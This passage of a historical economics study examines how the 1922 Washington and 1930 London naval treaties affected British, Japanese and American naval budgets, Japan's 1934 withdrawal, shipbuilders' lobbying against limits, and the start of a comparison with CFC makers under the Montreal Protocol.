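Takahashi got most of what he described. By O'Neil's figures, Japan's total defence spending fell from 924 million yen in 1921 to 579 million in 1924. Spending on naval equipment and aircraft fell from 314 million to 132 million, which accounts for just over half of the drop. The rest of the defence budget also shrank, so the money freed by the cap did not simply move to the army. However, Takahashi's small surplus came with some expenses. According to a July 1922 press report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, cancelling part of the building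 programme would save 38 million yen in the first year, but the same estimates set aside about £6 million, roughly 60 million yen, for scrapping and for construction under the agreement. The navy also discharged about 14,000 officers and men, and the government borrowed to pay their gratuities, as the British navy minister told Parliament in April 1925 (Hansard, 1925).

### Naval budgets before and after

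All three countries spent much less on arms in 1924 than in 1920, but the timing of the cuts suggests that the treaty did not cause them in two of the countries.

| Financial year | Britain, navy (£ million) | Japan, navy (million yen) | United States, all services ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–20 | 120 | – | 3,289 |
| 1920–21 | 84 | – | 1,755 |
| 1921–22 | 82 | 499 | 805 |
| 1922–23 | 65 | 394 | 664 |
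| 1923–24 | 59 | 276 | 619 |

The British figures are sums voted or requested up to 1921–22 and gross spending after that, so they are only roughly comparable. The first is the £120 million that Parliament had voted on account by December 1919 (Hansard, 1919). The others come from the Geddes committee, a historian (for 1920–21) and a ministerial answer in Hansard (1925). About three-fifths of the fall came before the treaty, much of it from sending wartime sailors home. The minister told the House of Commons that the navy had 407,317 men at the armistice and planned for at most 136,000 in 1920–21 (Hansard, 1920).

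The next fall in spending is the one the treaty could have affected. Before it knew the outcome in Washington, the Admiralty asked for £81.2 million for 1922–23, including £11.8 million for the four new capital ships. It spent £65.4 million. Cancelling the ships could therefore explain up to three-quarters of the difference, less whatever Britain spent that year on the two replacements. The rest came from the general economy drive, falling prices and lower upkeep for a smaller fleet. Another ministerial answer in Hansard (1925) indicates that by 1925 the navy cost about a third less than in 1914, after the Admiralty had allowed for higher prices and wages and left out pensions and the air arm.

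The United States saved even earlier. O'Neil's American series combines all the services, so it doesn't show warship spending separately, but about 93 per cent of the fall between the 1920 and 1924 financial years had happened by the end of June 1922, less than five months after the signing. Nearly all of that early fall reflects demobilisation. The navy still cost about $322 million in 1924, according to Hansard, or roughly half of American defence spending.

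Japan's naval budget was at its peak when the invitations went out. The navy had 499 million yen for 1921–22, and the government planned 479 million for the following year. In November 1921 it cut that to 394 million, according to a note to the Dutch naval staff summarised in Warshipsresearch's *Japanese preliminary defence budget* (2022). A year later the Taranaki Daily News (1922), a New Zealand paper, reported a further drop to 276 million. Nearly half of the total fall was therefore planned before anyone signed the treaty. But only 20 million yen of it clearly predates the month in which Hughes spoke, and the ministers who cut the estimate in November already knew that a treaty was possible. The finance minister said that the cut would not touch the eight-eight programme, but the Dutch doubted him.

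### What the treaty added

These dates partly support Costlow's argument that the treaty formally endorsed decisions each government had already made at home. In his account, Britain was cutting the navy under the Ten Year Rule, Congress was trying to balance the budget and placate the peace movement, and Katō had given up on the eight-eight fleet. Costlow is largely right about total spending in Britain and the United States.

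In the autumn of 1921, none of the three governments had decided on its own to stop building capital ships. American yards were working on the 1916 programme, and Japan kept building while its delegates negotiated. Britain had awarded contracts for its four ships and then suspended them.

Costlow's best evidence for Japan, Katō's own statements, also supports this reading. After hearing about the American invitation, Katō said there was "no chance of building an eight-eight fleet" and that he wanted to scrap the plan when given a chance. He had stopped believing in the programme but had not yet found a way to cancel it over his own officers' objections. The conference gave him a way to do so, and it let him trade ships Japan could not afford for real limits on the American fleet. He told colleagues that Japan gained by keeping the stronger powers "tied down" to the ratio, since without one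 they could pull much further ahead.

The treaty also made it less risky for each government to stop building. Without it, Congress might well have refused to pay for the 1916 ships, and Britain and Japan could then have stopped building too. But neither could count on this, because if either refused to agree to limits, Harding intended to use that refusal to get the money from Congress. Congress could also change its mind at every budget, while a capital ship takes years to build. In the repeated game set out earlier, a state holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same. The treaty gave all three governments reason to expect this for ten years, because a battleship under construction was easy to see.

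The treaty did not come into force until August 1923, but Japan announced a budget cut to 276 million yen in November 1922, after the American government had assured it that the next United States naval budget would follow the spirit of the conference. The Americans also promised that if the treaty failed for any reason, they would build nothing contrary to its spirit and would leave their Pacific fortifications as they were. The Japanese cabinet wanted the cut because money was short, but the assurance made the cut easier to defend against the navy.

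Costlow also argues, in some tension with his first point, that the treaty led politicians to expect further limits, which made them unwilling to pay even for ships it allowed. The British Admiralty found it unwise to ask for more aircraft carriers, and Congress hesitated to modernise ships that the next conference might scrap. He considers this harmful because it left both countries slow to rearm in the 1930s. But it also saved taxpayers money, so the treaty did more than ratify cuts that governments had already chosen.

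### Other reasons to sign

Money was on every delegation's mind, but so were other things, and some of them could have produced a treaty without a slump.

One factor was Britain's alliance with Japan, which dated from 1902 and seemed about to expire. Washington disliked it because it might put Britain on Japan's side in a war. Gamble's doctoral dissertation on the British decision, *Decline of the Dreadnought* (1993), surveys the historians, many of them Canadian, who considered the alliance the key to the conference. At a meeting of the empire's prime ministers in the summer of 1921, Canada's Arthur Meighen argued strongly against renewal. He did not win that point outright, but he helped steer the others towards a conference on the Pacific. The Americans made an end to the alliance a condition of any naval treaty, and a looser agreement among four powers replaced it. The alliance helps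 explain why the talks happened in 1921 and why they ranged so widely, but not why anyone scrapped a battleship, since Britain could have let it lapse and kept building.

Stability in the Pacific is a stronger explanation, above all for Japan. Katō believed that avoiding war with America by diplomacy was "the essence of national defense". By limiting both the American fleet and its bases, he made an American offensive across the ocean much harder. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) reprints a hostile American critic's similar argument from April 1922, that Japan had come to Washington for a strategic gain large enough to make further naval expansion unnecessary. If so, Japan's wish for security was hard to separate from its wish to save, because it could stop paying for ships once the treaty provided some of the safety they were meant to provide.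 Many Japanese naval officers disagreed, and one of them, Katō Kanji, shouted that war with America had begun on the day Japan accepted 60 per cent. His side of the navy eventually took Japan out of the treaty system.

Lloyd George also feared that a naval race could end in war, as the race with Germany had. But Gamble finds that both the cabinet and the Admiralty thought the chance of war with the United States was remote or nil. Andrade (1966), in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, holds that naval conferences succeeded when the underlying quarrels were mild and failed when they were deep. Mild quarrels made a treaty possible, but they don't explain its timing, because Britain and the United States had also been on good terms in 1919 and reached only a temporary truce over their navies that year. By 1921 the slump had arrived and Harding had replaced Wilson,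 who had been too ill to negotiate, and either change could account for the timing.

The influence of public revulsion at war is difficult to measure, because in 1921 people who hated war and people who hated taxes were asking for the same thing. They wrote mostly about money. Borah's resolution referred to naval expenditures, and the newspaper owner Lord Northcliffe asked why nations should waste "thousands of millions on probably useless battleships" when they could pay for research into cancer and tuberculosis. The same hostility to naval spending had existed in Germany before 1914, but the Kaiser and Tirpitz could ignore it. The United States was the one country that could easily have afforded the race, but the budget motive had force there because the voters' representatives controlled the money.

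Gamble prefers the explanation suggested by Northcliffe's word "useless", and thinks historians have leaned too heavily on British poverty. In 1920 the head of the navy estimated that four new capital ships would keep Britain roughly level with the Americans. They would have cost about £38 million, or less than £13 million a year over three years, in a national budget of more than £1,400 million. Gamble concludes that competition was "unwelcome rather than impossible". The Admiralty requested £11.8 million for the ships in 1922–23, which suggests his yearly figure is about right. But his comparison slightly understates the burden, because the Admiralty had more ships in mind after these four and the Americans could have answered each one. Even £13 million was about 15 per cent of the navy's budget, at a time when the Treasury wanted every department to shrink.

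In Gamble's account, ministers balked at the price of new capital ships because the war had made them doubt the battleship and fear the submarine, which had nearly cut off Britain's imports in 1917. A cabinet inquiry into the capital ship's future produced conflicting reports in the spring of 1921. Lloyd George thought that naval construction was "in a fluid state" and distrusted his admirals' advice. The cabinet approved the four ships that July, and in return the Admiralty agreed to cut costs and keep fewer capital ships in full commission. The cabinet called the new ships replacements to avoid giving American supporters of a big navy an argument.

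Britain's conduct at the conference fits Gamble's explanation better than it fits simple thrift. The cabinet accepted the ten-year holiday in battleship building over the objections of the Admiralty and its own delegation, but it refused any limit on the smaller ships that hunted submarines. It also repeatedly told its chief delegate to ask for the abolition of submarines. A government that only wanted to save money would have welcomed Hughes's proposal to cap cruisers and destroyers as well.

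Doubts about the battleship explain much less about the American and Japanese decisions. A senator who dined with Harding said the president felt "very strongly about having our six battle cruisers built", and Japan's admirals wanted all sixteen of their new capital ships. But ministers in all three countries found it easier to agree to cap the most expensive type of warship because they could still build others. By the middle of the decade, according to an answer in Hansard, Japan was spending between 16 and 22 million yen each on eight new cruisers.

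## The naval caps in the Depression, 1930 to 1936

A shortage of money was not enough to preserve the naval caps in the Depression. After 1929 trade and tax revenue collapsed in the United States, Britain and Japan, and in April 1930 the three governments extended their limits to almost every class of warship. But Fanning (1994) finds in *Peace and Disarmament* that more and more countries lost interest in disarmament as the slump deepened. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and two years later every limit on the number of warships lapsed.

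### The London treaty of 1930

After 1922 the three navies competed in cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which the Washington treaty had left uncapped. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this because Britain and the United States could not agree. The treaty also allowed its parties to start replacing their oldest battleships from 1931, so they would have been paying for new ones in the worst years of the slump.

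In the London Naval Treaty, signed on 22 April 1930, the parties promised not to start building replacement battleships before 1937. The three largest navies together gave up nine old battleships and also accepted caps on their smaller ships.

| Tons | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (8-inch guns) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
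| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

France and Italy signed the treaty but stayed out of these caps. They did not ratify it until November 1936, eight weeks before it expired, according to the page *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* in the UK Parliament's treaty database.

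In the treaty's preamble, which the naval history site NavWeaps reprints, the parties aimed to "prevent the dangers and reduce the burdens inherent in competitive armaments". President Herbert Hoover stressed the burdens. He admitted that the exact reduction in tonnage was hard to estimate, but TIME's *Saved* ran his statement under a headline that put the saving at a billion dollars. Congress, however, had not been paying for a fleet as large as the treaty allowed, so much of Hoover's saving was money the United States might never have spent.

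### Hamaguchi and the gold standard

The treaty was most useful to the Japanese government. Hamaguchi Osachi became prime minister in July 1929, promising to cut spending, promote arms reduction and return Japan to the gold standard, under which a country exchanges its currency for gold at a fixed rate. He appointed Inoue Junnosuke, a former head of the central bank, as finance minister. The Ministry of Finance's own history covers what followed in the chapter *金解禁と緊縮財政* ("Lifting the Gold Embargo and Fiscal Austerity").

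Japan returned to the gold standard on 11 January 1930 at the rate it had abandoned in 1917. Six months earlier, the yen had been trading about 11 per cent below that rate. The return made Japanese goods more expensive abroad, and unless prices at home fell, Japan would import too much and lose its gold. To bring prices down, Inoue wanted the government and the public to spend less. He cut the 1929 budget after the financial year had begun, and his 1930 budget was nearly a tenth smaller than the original 1929 budget. It was the first since 1907 to include no borrowing for ordinary government spending.

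Inoue also needed foreign lenders. Bonds worth £23.4 million, left over from a 1905 loan, were due for repayment in January 1931, and he hoped banks in London and New York would refinance them. He told an audience in Osaka that foreigners would not lend to a country that failed to put its finances in order. His ministry put off the loan talks until the naval delegates had settled, because it feared that asking for money during the conference would weaken Japan's position there. The delegates reached agreement on 10 April, and the banks signed on 9 May.

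Japan's finance ministry sent its own officials to the naval conference. One of them, Kaya Okinori, proposed a way to satisfy the admirals and still save money. Japan could insist on 70 per cent of American strength, as the navy wished, but press all the powers, including France, to lower their totals, so that 70 per cent would mean fewer ships. The naval officers on the delegation rejected this because they cared about the size of the fleet as well as the ratio.

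The finance ministry's history states that Hamaguchi's main reason for concluding the treaty was to free naval money and lighten the burden on taxpayers, though a finance ministry may be inclined to emphasise the budget. Kawada (2004), in *Hamaguchi Osachi and the London Naval Treaty of 1930*, thinks that historians have overstated the budget, and that Hamaguchi and his opponents were really arguing about Japan's policy towards the United States and China and its place among the powers. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* treats retrenchment and conciliation abroad as twin policies that both depended on the treaty. Both policies gave Hamaguchi a reason to sign, so the way his cabinet divided the savings is better evidence of which mattered more to him than the fact that he signed.

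### How Japan divided the savings

The government had set aside 508 million yen for building warships in the financial years 1931 to 1936, and the treaty made much of that building unnecessary. Inoue wanted to use the money for tax cuts, but the navy wanted to spend it on every ship the treaty still allowed, and on aircraft, shore facilities and types of vessel that the treaty did not limit, to make up for what it had lost in London.

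The navy minister, Abo Kiyokazu, asked for 525 million yen, which was more than the whole reserve. The finance ministry offered 325 million. After about a month of bargaining, the two ministries agreed on 9 November 1930 on 374 million for the navy and 134 million for tax cuts. Inoue also had to promise that the government would keep money available after 1936 to fill any remaining gaps. According to *Katō's final years*, a book chapter on Admiral Katō Kanji, the deputy navy minister had complained in October, during the talks, that with such an allocation "the Navy can move neither hand nor foot".

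Taxpayers therefore received about a quarter of the money. The cuts to the taxes on land, business profits, textiles and sugar were worth 25.6 million yen in a full year, less than 2 per cent of the 1931 budget, and only 9.1 million in 1931 itself. The opposition attacked them as too small. The other three-quarters was displaced spending or went into ships below the ceiling. A cabinet that cared only about the budget would have resisted this spending harder. Hamaguchi probably accepted it to get the treaty past the navy, which suggests that Kawada is right that saving money was not the treaty's only purpose.

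### The split in the Japanese navy

Before the conference, Japan's cabinet had adopted the navy's three demands: 70 per cent of American tonnage in smaller ships overall, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. The treaty's tonnages gave Japan 69.75 per cent overall, just short of the first demand, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers and about two-thirds of the submarine tonnage it wanted.

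Katō Kanji, who had angrily opposed the 60 per cent ratio in 1922, was now chief of the naval staff. He tried to appeal to the emperor to block the treaty. When the cabinet told its delegates to sign anyway, he and his allies argued that it had usurped the emperor's command of the armed forces, because the size of the fleet was a military matter that required the staff's consent. The opposition party and right-wing groups made the same accusation. The navy split into a "treaty faction", based mainly in the navy ministry, which held that Japan could not win a building race with the United States, and a "fleet faction" around Katō, which wanted to end the ratios.

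With the support of public opinion and senior statesmen, Hamaguchi's cabinet initially prevailed, and Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October. In May the Taranaki Daily News's *Japan and Naval Pact* (1930) had called the cabinet's defiance of the naval staff the most important step yet in breaking the political power of the army and navy. But on 14 November, five days after the two ministries had divided the savings, a young right-winger angry about the treaty shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station. His injuries forced him to resign the following April. In 1933 and 1934 a navy minister sympathetic to the fleet faction pushed leading members of the treaty faction out of the service.

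### Takahashi borrows for arms

Inoue had returned Japan to the gold standard just as the world economy was collapsing. Japanese prices fell by 17 per cent in 1930 and 15 per cent in 1931, and the value of foreign trade fell by 30 and then 21 per cent. Because prices abroad were falling too, Japanese goods remained too expensive and gold flowed out of the country. Tax receipts fell short of every forecast. On 18 September 1931 the Japanese army began its conquest of Manchuria, and three days later Britain left the gold standard. By December Inoue himself had accepted higher taxes and borrowing for the next year's budget, and the government then fell.

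His successor was Takahashi Korekiyo, who as premier in 1921 had looked forward to "a little surplus" from the Washington conference. Takahashi immediately took Japan off the gold standard. The yen fell, exports recovered, and the government sold its bonds to the central bank instead of raising taxes. He paid for relief in the countryside and for the army in Manchuria. The Ministry of Finance explains that it raised military spending as one means of reviving the economy. For a time, then, the official in charge of the budget had a reason to order weapons instead of limiting them.

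TIME reported that the provisional budget for 1933–34 was the largest in Japan's history, with a deficit equal to about two-fifths of it. The navy's spending rose every year.

| Financial year | Navy (million yen) | Share of government spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1931–32 | about 230 | 15% |
| 1933–34 | 404 | – |
| 1934–35 | 488 | 23% |
| 1935–36 | 530 | – |
| 1936–37 | about 590 | 26% |

The first and last amounts are estimates from the navy's share of the budget, and the figure for 1934–35 is what parliament voted, according to TIME. Spending on warship construction alone rose from 78 million yen in 1933 to 176 million in 1935. In 1935 the navy cost more than the 499 million yen it had received in 1921–22, when Japan was still trying to build sixteen new capital ships. Throughout these years the treaties still limited how many ships Japan could have, but they no longer limited what the navy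 cost.

Takahashi had not meant the borrowing to be permanent. His ministry wanted to spend no more on arms than recovery required, and the services wanted far more. In September 1933, according to the Pahiatua Herald's *Army and Navy* (1933), government departments asked for 3 billion yen against expected revenue of 1.3 billion, and the army and navy alone asked for as much as the entire revenue. A week later, the Ashburton Guardian's *Japan's Budget* (1933) reported that the finance minister had said publicly that national defence had to come first and that plans to repair the finances would have to wait.

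In the second half of 1934 exports stopped growing because other countries were boycotting Japanese goods. Fujii Masanobu, who had replaced Takahashi that July, started to raise taxes. Takahashi then returned and set out to reduce bond sales year by year, because he feared that the government would soon be unable to find buyers. In November 1935 he held the service ministers to a compromise after an all-night meeting. But the army and navy still got 48 per cent of the total, their largest peacetime sum, according to the Otago Daily Times's *Japanese Budget* (1935). Rebel soldiers murdered Takahashi on 26 February 1936. By June, the New Zealand Herald's *Japan's Defence* (1936) was reporting that the next defence budget was expected to rise by £11.5 million, about a sixth.

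### Warships as work for the unemployed

In the United States the Depression at first discouraged naval building, but it later led to public works spending that funded it. In June 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt allotted the navy $238 million for new ships from a public works fund that Congress had created. When Britain objected to the American programme, Secretary of State Cordell Hull answered that its purpose was to employ some of the country's 12 million jobless, according to III Publishing's summary of his memoirs. Hull had a diplomatic reason to say this, but the source of the money partly supports his claim.

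Unemployment lowers the net cost of a warship. If a destroyer costs $5 million, and the government would otherwise pay $2 million in relief to the people who build it, the net cost to the taxpayer is $3 million. This reduces k, the yearly cost of an arms race in the repeated game described earlier, and so weakens one of the reasons to keep a cap. Before 1914, some in Germany had argued against a one-year pause in building because they feared it would leave shipyards idle. American yards were already idle in 1933, and the government was looking for things to build.

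In March 1934 the Vinson–Trammell Act authorised the navy to build up to the full strength that the treaties allowed. The Senate passed the bill by 65 votes to 18. TIME put the cost at between $750 million and $1 billion over seven years, for one aircraft carrier, 65 destroyers, 30 submarines and enough aircraft for a fleet of that size. That is close to the billion dollars that Hoover's treaty was supposed to save. The treaty limits had become a target, and supporters of a larger navy could present their programme as no more than the United States had already agreed to have.

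The Roosevelt administration nevertheless wanted the treaties to continue. The American fleet was still well below its limits, so the administration could create all the jobs it wanted without breaking them. Keeping to the treaties was therefore easy, and American adherence in 1934 is weak evidence of what Congress would have done once the yards had filled the quota.

### Britain and its Treasury

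In March 1932, after Japanese forces had attacked Shanghai, the British cabinet dropped the Ten Year Rule and its assumption of peace. But it said the services should not treat this as permission to spend more, given the state of the country's finances. In 1934 the chancellor, Neville Chamberlain, cut the armed services' five-year rearmament plan by roughly a third, and he preferred bombers to battleships. Britain had officially stopped assuming peace several years before it was willing to pay to prepare for war.

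Britain's policy on ships changed faster than its budget. The navy minister, Sir Bolton Eyres-Monsell, told the Commons that Britain had been building small cruisers "in the hope that other nations would follow our lead". TIME's *The Commons* reports that he then announced a switch to large cruisers, because the United States and Japan had not followed. About four years after the London treaty, Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister who had presided over it, announced a policy of expanding the navy. TIME counted this as a victory for Admiral Beatty, who had long complained of the treaty's "strangle hold". Unlike Japan, Britain still tried to get the limits renewed.

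### The exit rule and Japan's notice

Article XXIII of the 1922 Washington treaty, which Papers Past reproduces, kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. If no party gave notice by 31 December 1934, the treaty would continue until two years after one did. Notice from one party would end it for all of them. The London treaty expired on 31 December 1936 whether or not anyone gave notice, and its Article 23, also in Papers Past, committed the parties to meet in 1935 and write a replacement.

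A country had to give two years' notice before leaving, which protected the others from surprise, as the eighteen months in the Argentine-Chilean pact had done. But everybody also knew, fourteen years ahead, when the first chance to leave would come. The Japanese services called the period after the treaty the "treatyless era" and drew up expansion plans for it. According to the Ministry of Finance, their demands grew more intense as the date approached. A cap with a known end can start to fail before that date, and here the expected end was already raising budgets two or three years early.

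Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the first deadline. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, so that it would not appear to be the one breaking up the system, but none agreed. In the note delivered by its ambassador in Washington, Saito Hiroshi, Japan objected to the ratio system and denied any wish for "naval aggrandisement" (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Saito had told an audience in Philadelphia that November that Japan wanted a common upper limit for all navies, according to Papers Past's *No Ratios*. He later said that Japan would discard half its fleet to get one, according to Papers Past's *Japan to Act*.

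In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) accepted that Japan, like any nation, had the right not to renew a treaty. In an earlier draft, which the U.S. State Department had cabled to London for comment, he hoped for a new agreement that would spare nations "avoidable or extravagant expenditures on armament", which shows that American officials were still using the economic argument. But he rejected a common limit because nations had different defence needs, so equal fleets would not make them equally secure.

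The caps on numbers stayed in force for two years after the notice, and Britain laid the keels of two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. Before the caps expired, the parties met again in London, and Japan walked out on 15 January 1936. Britain, the United States and France then signed a new treaty to run until the end of 1942. Military Wiki notes that Japan's absence made it impossible to agree on numbers, so the treaty limited only the size of ships and guns, with an escape clause in case others exceeded the limits.

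### Why Japan left

The date of the notice is weaker evidence than it looks, because Japan could not lawfully have left earlier and its government may have wanted to go at any time after 1931. But money was not plentiful when it left. Fujii had been raising taxes that autumn, and Takahashi was about to ration bond sales. The government left the cap although its own finance ministry thought Japan could not afford the alternative.

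The conquest of Manchuria gave Japan a larger reason to want a fleet. In 1922 it had promised, along with eight other powers, to respect China's independence. An American diplomatic telegram of December 1934, since published by the State Department, described Japan's breach of this promise as illegal but its withdrawal from the naval treaty as lawful. If the United States tried to enforce the promise, it would have to act by sea. The army began the conquest while Inoue was still cutting budgets and Japan was still on the gold standard, so strategy had changed before the limits on spending eased. In the game's terms, the conquest raised b, the prize for getting ahead.

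The Japanese navy also expected less resistance than before. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, argue that the Depression turned Americans inward, and that Japanese naval leaders concluded that American wealth would not matter if American politicians were unwilling to spend it. Such a belief removes the threat that sustains a cap, which is that the rival will answer a breach by building. In the earlier example, with a prize of 10, a net cost of 3, no danger and a δ of 0.8, a breach is worth −5 if the rival builds in response. If the rival never responds, the cheat gains 10 − 3 = 7 every year, which is worth 7/(1 − 0.8) = 35. No realistic saving from keeping the cap could outweigh that.

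The huge American programme of the late 1930s proved this belief wrong, but it is harder to say whether it was unreasonable in 1934. The Vinson–Trammell Act had passed nine months before the notice, but it only authorised ships up to the treaty limits, and Congress still had to vote the money. Maurer and Maurer add that Roosevelt kept trying restraint even after Japan walked out in 1936. The act may also have given Japan a reason to end the treaty. While the United States left its quota unfilled, Japan's fleet was stronger relative to the American one than the treaty ratio provided, and Japan would lose that advantage if the United States built its full share.

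Status mattered to many Japanese, and the decision to leave was popular. The Waikato Times's *Washington Treaty* (1934) describes naval authorities joyfully sending the news by wireless to squadrons and bases. But the ratio had been just as insulting in 1922 and 1930, when Japan signed, so resentment alone can't explain why Japan left. Saito's offer to give up half the fleet, if sincere, would have satisfied pride and saved a great deal of money. It would also have given Japan command of its own waters, because Britain and the United States had to spread an equal fleet over several oceans. Japan thus had reasons of both status and strategy to make the offer, but neither Washington nor London could accept it.

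Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, points to the design of the system, which did not cover all countries or all weapons. Brazil had upset the Argentine-Chilean pact without being a party to it, and Germany was a growing worry for Britain by 1935. But Japan, which ended the Washington limits, was a member of the system and objected to the part of it that worked.

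The biggest change inside Japan was that the civilian government had lost much of its power to refuse the navy. In 1930 a cabinet short of money overrode the naval staff. Within six years assassins had attacked Hamaguchi, Inoue and Takahashi, the three politicians most responsible for holding down military spending. Inoue and Takahashi were killed, and Hamaguchi later died of his wounds. The finance ministry still wanted to save money in 1934, but its minister now bargained over the size of the navy's increase. Hamaguchi's treaty had saved taxpayers 134 million yen over six years, but it had also contributed to this change. The quarrel over the emperor's command brought together the right wing and the officers, who wanted to spend far more, and the ministry's own history traces the later violence against finance ministers to that quarrel.

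Borrowing then let Japan pay for what the armed services wanted. On the gold standard, Japan could hardly have run the deficits of 1933 and 1934, whoever was in charge, because gold would have left the country. But Britain had left the gold standard three months before Japan, and the United States left it in 1933. Both could then borrow more freely, and the American government was even looking for ways to spend, yet both tried to keep the caps. Being able to borrow removed an obstacle to abandoning the caps, but only in Japan were the people who wanted to abandon them strong enough to do so.

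## Private firms under a cap: warship builders and CFC makers

A naval cap saves a treasury money by taking orders away from shipbuilders, so they have reason to object. The builders could do little in 1922, but in 1927 three American companies paid a man to work against a further agreement at Geneva. In 1987 governments capped a product that private firms sold to private customers. Under the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their output of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans that damage the ozone layer. The largest maker supported the agreement.

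### Cancelled ships and idle yards

The Washington treaty stopped work on thirteen American capital ships. Six were in the navy's own yards, and Bethlehem Steel, Newport News Shipbuilding and New York Shipbuilding were building the other seven. The treaty let the navy finish two of those seven as aircraft carriers, the *Lexington* at a Bethlehem yard and the *Saratoga* at New York Shipbuilding.

A government that cancels a ship normally has to pay the builder for work done and materials bought. Britain had little work to pay for, because it had suspended the contracts for its four new ships within a month of ordering them. The United States had more to pay for, because its six newest battleships were between a tenth and two-fifths complete. These payments reduce the saving at first, but they don't replace the years of work that a yard expected from a programme. Britain's two permitted replacements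 went to Armstrong Whitworth and Cammell Laird, neither of which had been due to build any of the cancelled four.

Several yards closed in the following years. William Cramp & Sons of Philadelphia, an old warship builder, stopped building ships in 1927. Beardmore, which had lost one of the four British contracts, closed its Dalmuir yard on the Clyde in 1930. The treaty was only one cause, because the war had left the world with too many merchant ships and yards.

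The big British arms makers, Vickers and Armstrong Whitworth, had both moved into civilian products after the war. Armstrong lost heavily on a paper mill in Newfoundland, and in 1927 the Bank of England helped arrange a merger of the two firms' armament and naval shipbuilding businesses as Vickers-Armstrongs, with Vickers in control. The remaining firms could now survive on fewer orders, but the country also had less capacity to rearm. By the late 1930s Britain could not make enough armour plate for its new warships and bought some from Czechoslovakia. Counting only the ships Britain didn't build therefore overstates what it saved.

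### Why the builders could not stop the treaty

Private yards depended on government orders for battleships. Once the three largest navies had agreed to stop ordering, a builder could look for a foreign buyer, but the treaty also limited the size and guns of ships built for other countries, and few of those countries could afford a battleship. The builders had little time to organise because Hughes had kept his plan secret until the conference opened. In the United States, the navy's own yards were doing almost half of the work, so the companies could not even warn that the skills would disappear.

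The builders could only try to persuade their customer, the government, to change its mind. A cruiser limit agreed at Geneva in 1927 would have reduced the orders they could hope for, though they had no contract to defend there.

### William Shearer at Geneva

William Shearer was a naval publicist who had opposed the Washington treaty before the shipbuilders hired him. The United Press Association's *U.S. Naval Scandal* reported that he had sought a court order to stop the navy sinking ships under the treaty, and that he claimed four admirals had asked him in 1924 to spread information against naval reductions. According to Time's *Lobbyist Shearer*, he spent six weeks at Geneva circulating statistics that would keep the British and Americans apart on cruisers, and claimed credit when the conference failed. The following year he was in Washington, giving congressmen much the same material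 to support a bill for fifteen cruisers.

The public learned who had paid him because he sued Bethlehem, Newport News and New York Shipbuilding's parent company for $257,655 in back pay. Time's *Arson* reports his claim that the companies had already paid him $25,000 and that he had spent sums "well up in six figures" to break up the conference. Senator Borah, whose resolution had helped bring about the Washington conference, then persuaded the Senate to order an inquiry, as Time's *Epic Lobby* reported in 1929.

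The president of New York Shipbuilding testified at the hearings that the three companies had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all. The Australian Press Association's *Big Navies* reported his testimony that shipbuilders had also spent $143,000 on the campaign for the Merchant Marine Act of 1928, which subsidised American merchant shipping. They had thus spent about three times as much on winning other work as on Shearer.

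It was harder to show who had authorised Shearer. Charles Schwab, Bethlehem's chairman, called the hiring most unwise, said he had heard of it only months later, and hesitantly named a vice-president as responsible, according to the Australian Press Association's *Payments to Geneva Agent*. In a letter to President Hoover, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, Bethlehem said its leaders first learned of Shearer in December 1927. Yet in March 1929, according to the United Press Association's *American Shipbuilders*, Shearer was still writing to the president of Newport News to claim that a secret British document he had obtained had influenced the cruiser bill in the Senate. That letter shows only that he thought Newport News would want to know.

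No witness could prove that Shearer had changed the outcome at Geneva. The reporter Drew Pearson testified that Shearer seemed a real influence against goodwill between Britain and America and was often with the naval experts (Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. Naval Scandal* (1929)). Viscount Bridgeman, Britain's navy minister at the time, complained in a letter that propaganda had misrepresented his acceptance of American parity, according to a summary in The Times' *Against Britain*. But Shearer said under oath that no American delegate had wanted the talks to fail, and that he did not claim to have broken them up, according to the Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist*. His own word is weak evidence, because he had reason to exaggerate his role when suing for his fee and to play it down in front of senators.

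Later events suggest that Shearer's influence was limited. In 1930 Britain and the United States agreed on cruisers in London, although the shipbuilders wanted orders as much as ever. Both countries had new leaders by then, and Fanning thinks the failure at Geneva helped prepare the way for the agreement. Secrecy was probably Shearer's main asset. Congressman J. V. McClintic complained that Shearer had never let anyone know the companies were paying him, and accused him of cooperating with Admiral Hilary Jones, an American naval adviser. Hoover rejected the charge about the admiral in *Telegram Denying Association of Admiral Hilary Jones With William B. Shearer*.

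A Senate committee under Gerald Nye of North Dakota investigated the arms industry again from 1934 to 1936. It questioned shipbuilders, bankers and arms makers about war profits and bribes to foreign officials, and it suspected that the large yards had divided up the navy's 1933 contracts, which the companies denied. Most of its members wanted the government to take over much of the industry. But the committee found little hard evidence that arms makers had conspired to start wars, and the Senate cut off its funds in 1936 after Nye attacked the late President Wilson. Its documents could show what firms had earned and whom they had paid, but not whether a government would have disarmed without their lobbying.

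### CFCs before the Protocol

Members of the du Pont family, whose company had made explosives for the First World War, were among Nye's witnesses. By the 1970s DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs. These gases are cheap, stable and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and aerosol cans, and to clean circuit boards. Their stability lets them drift up intact to the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974.

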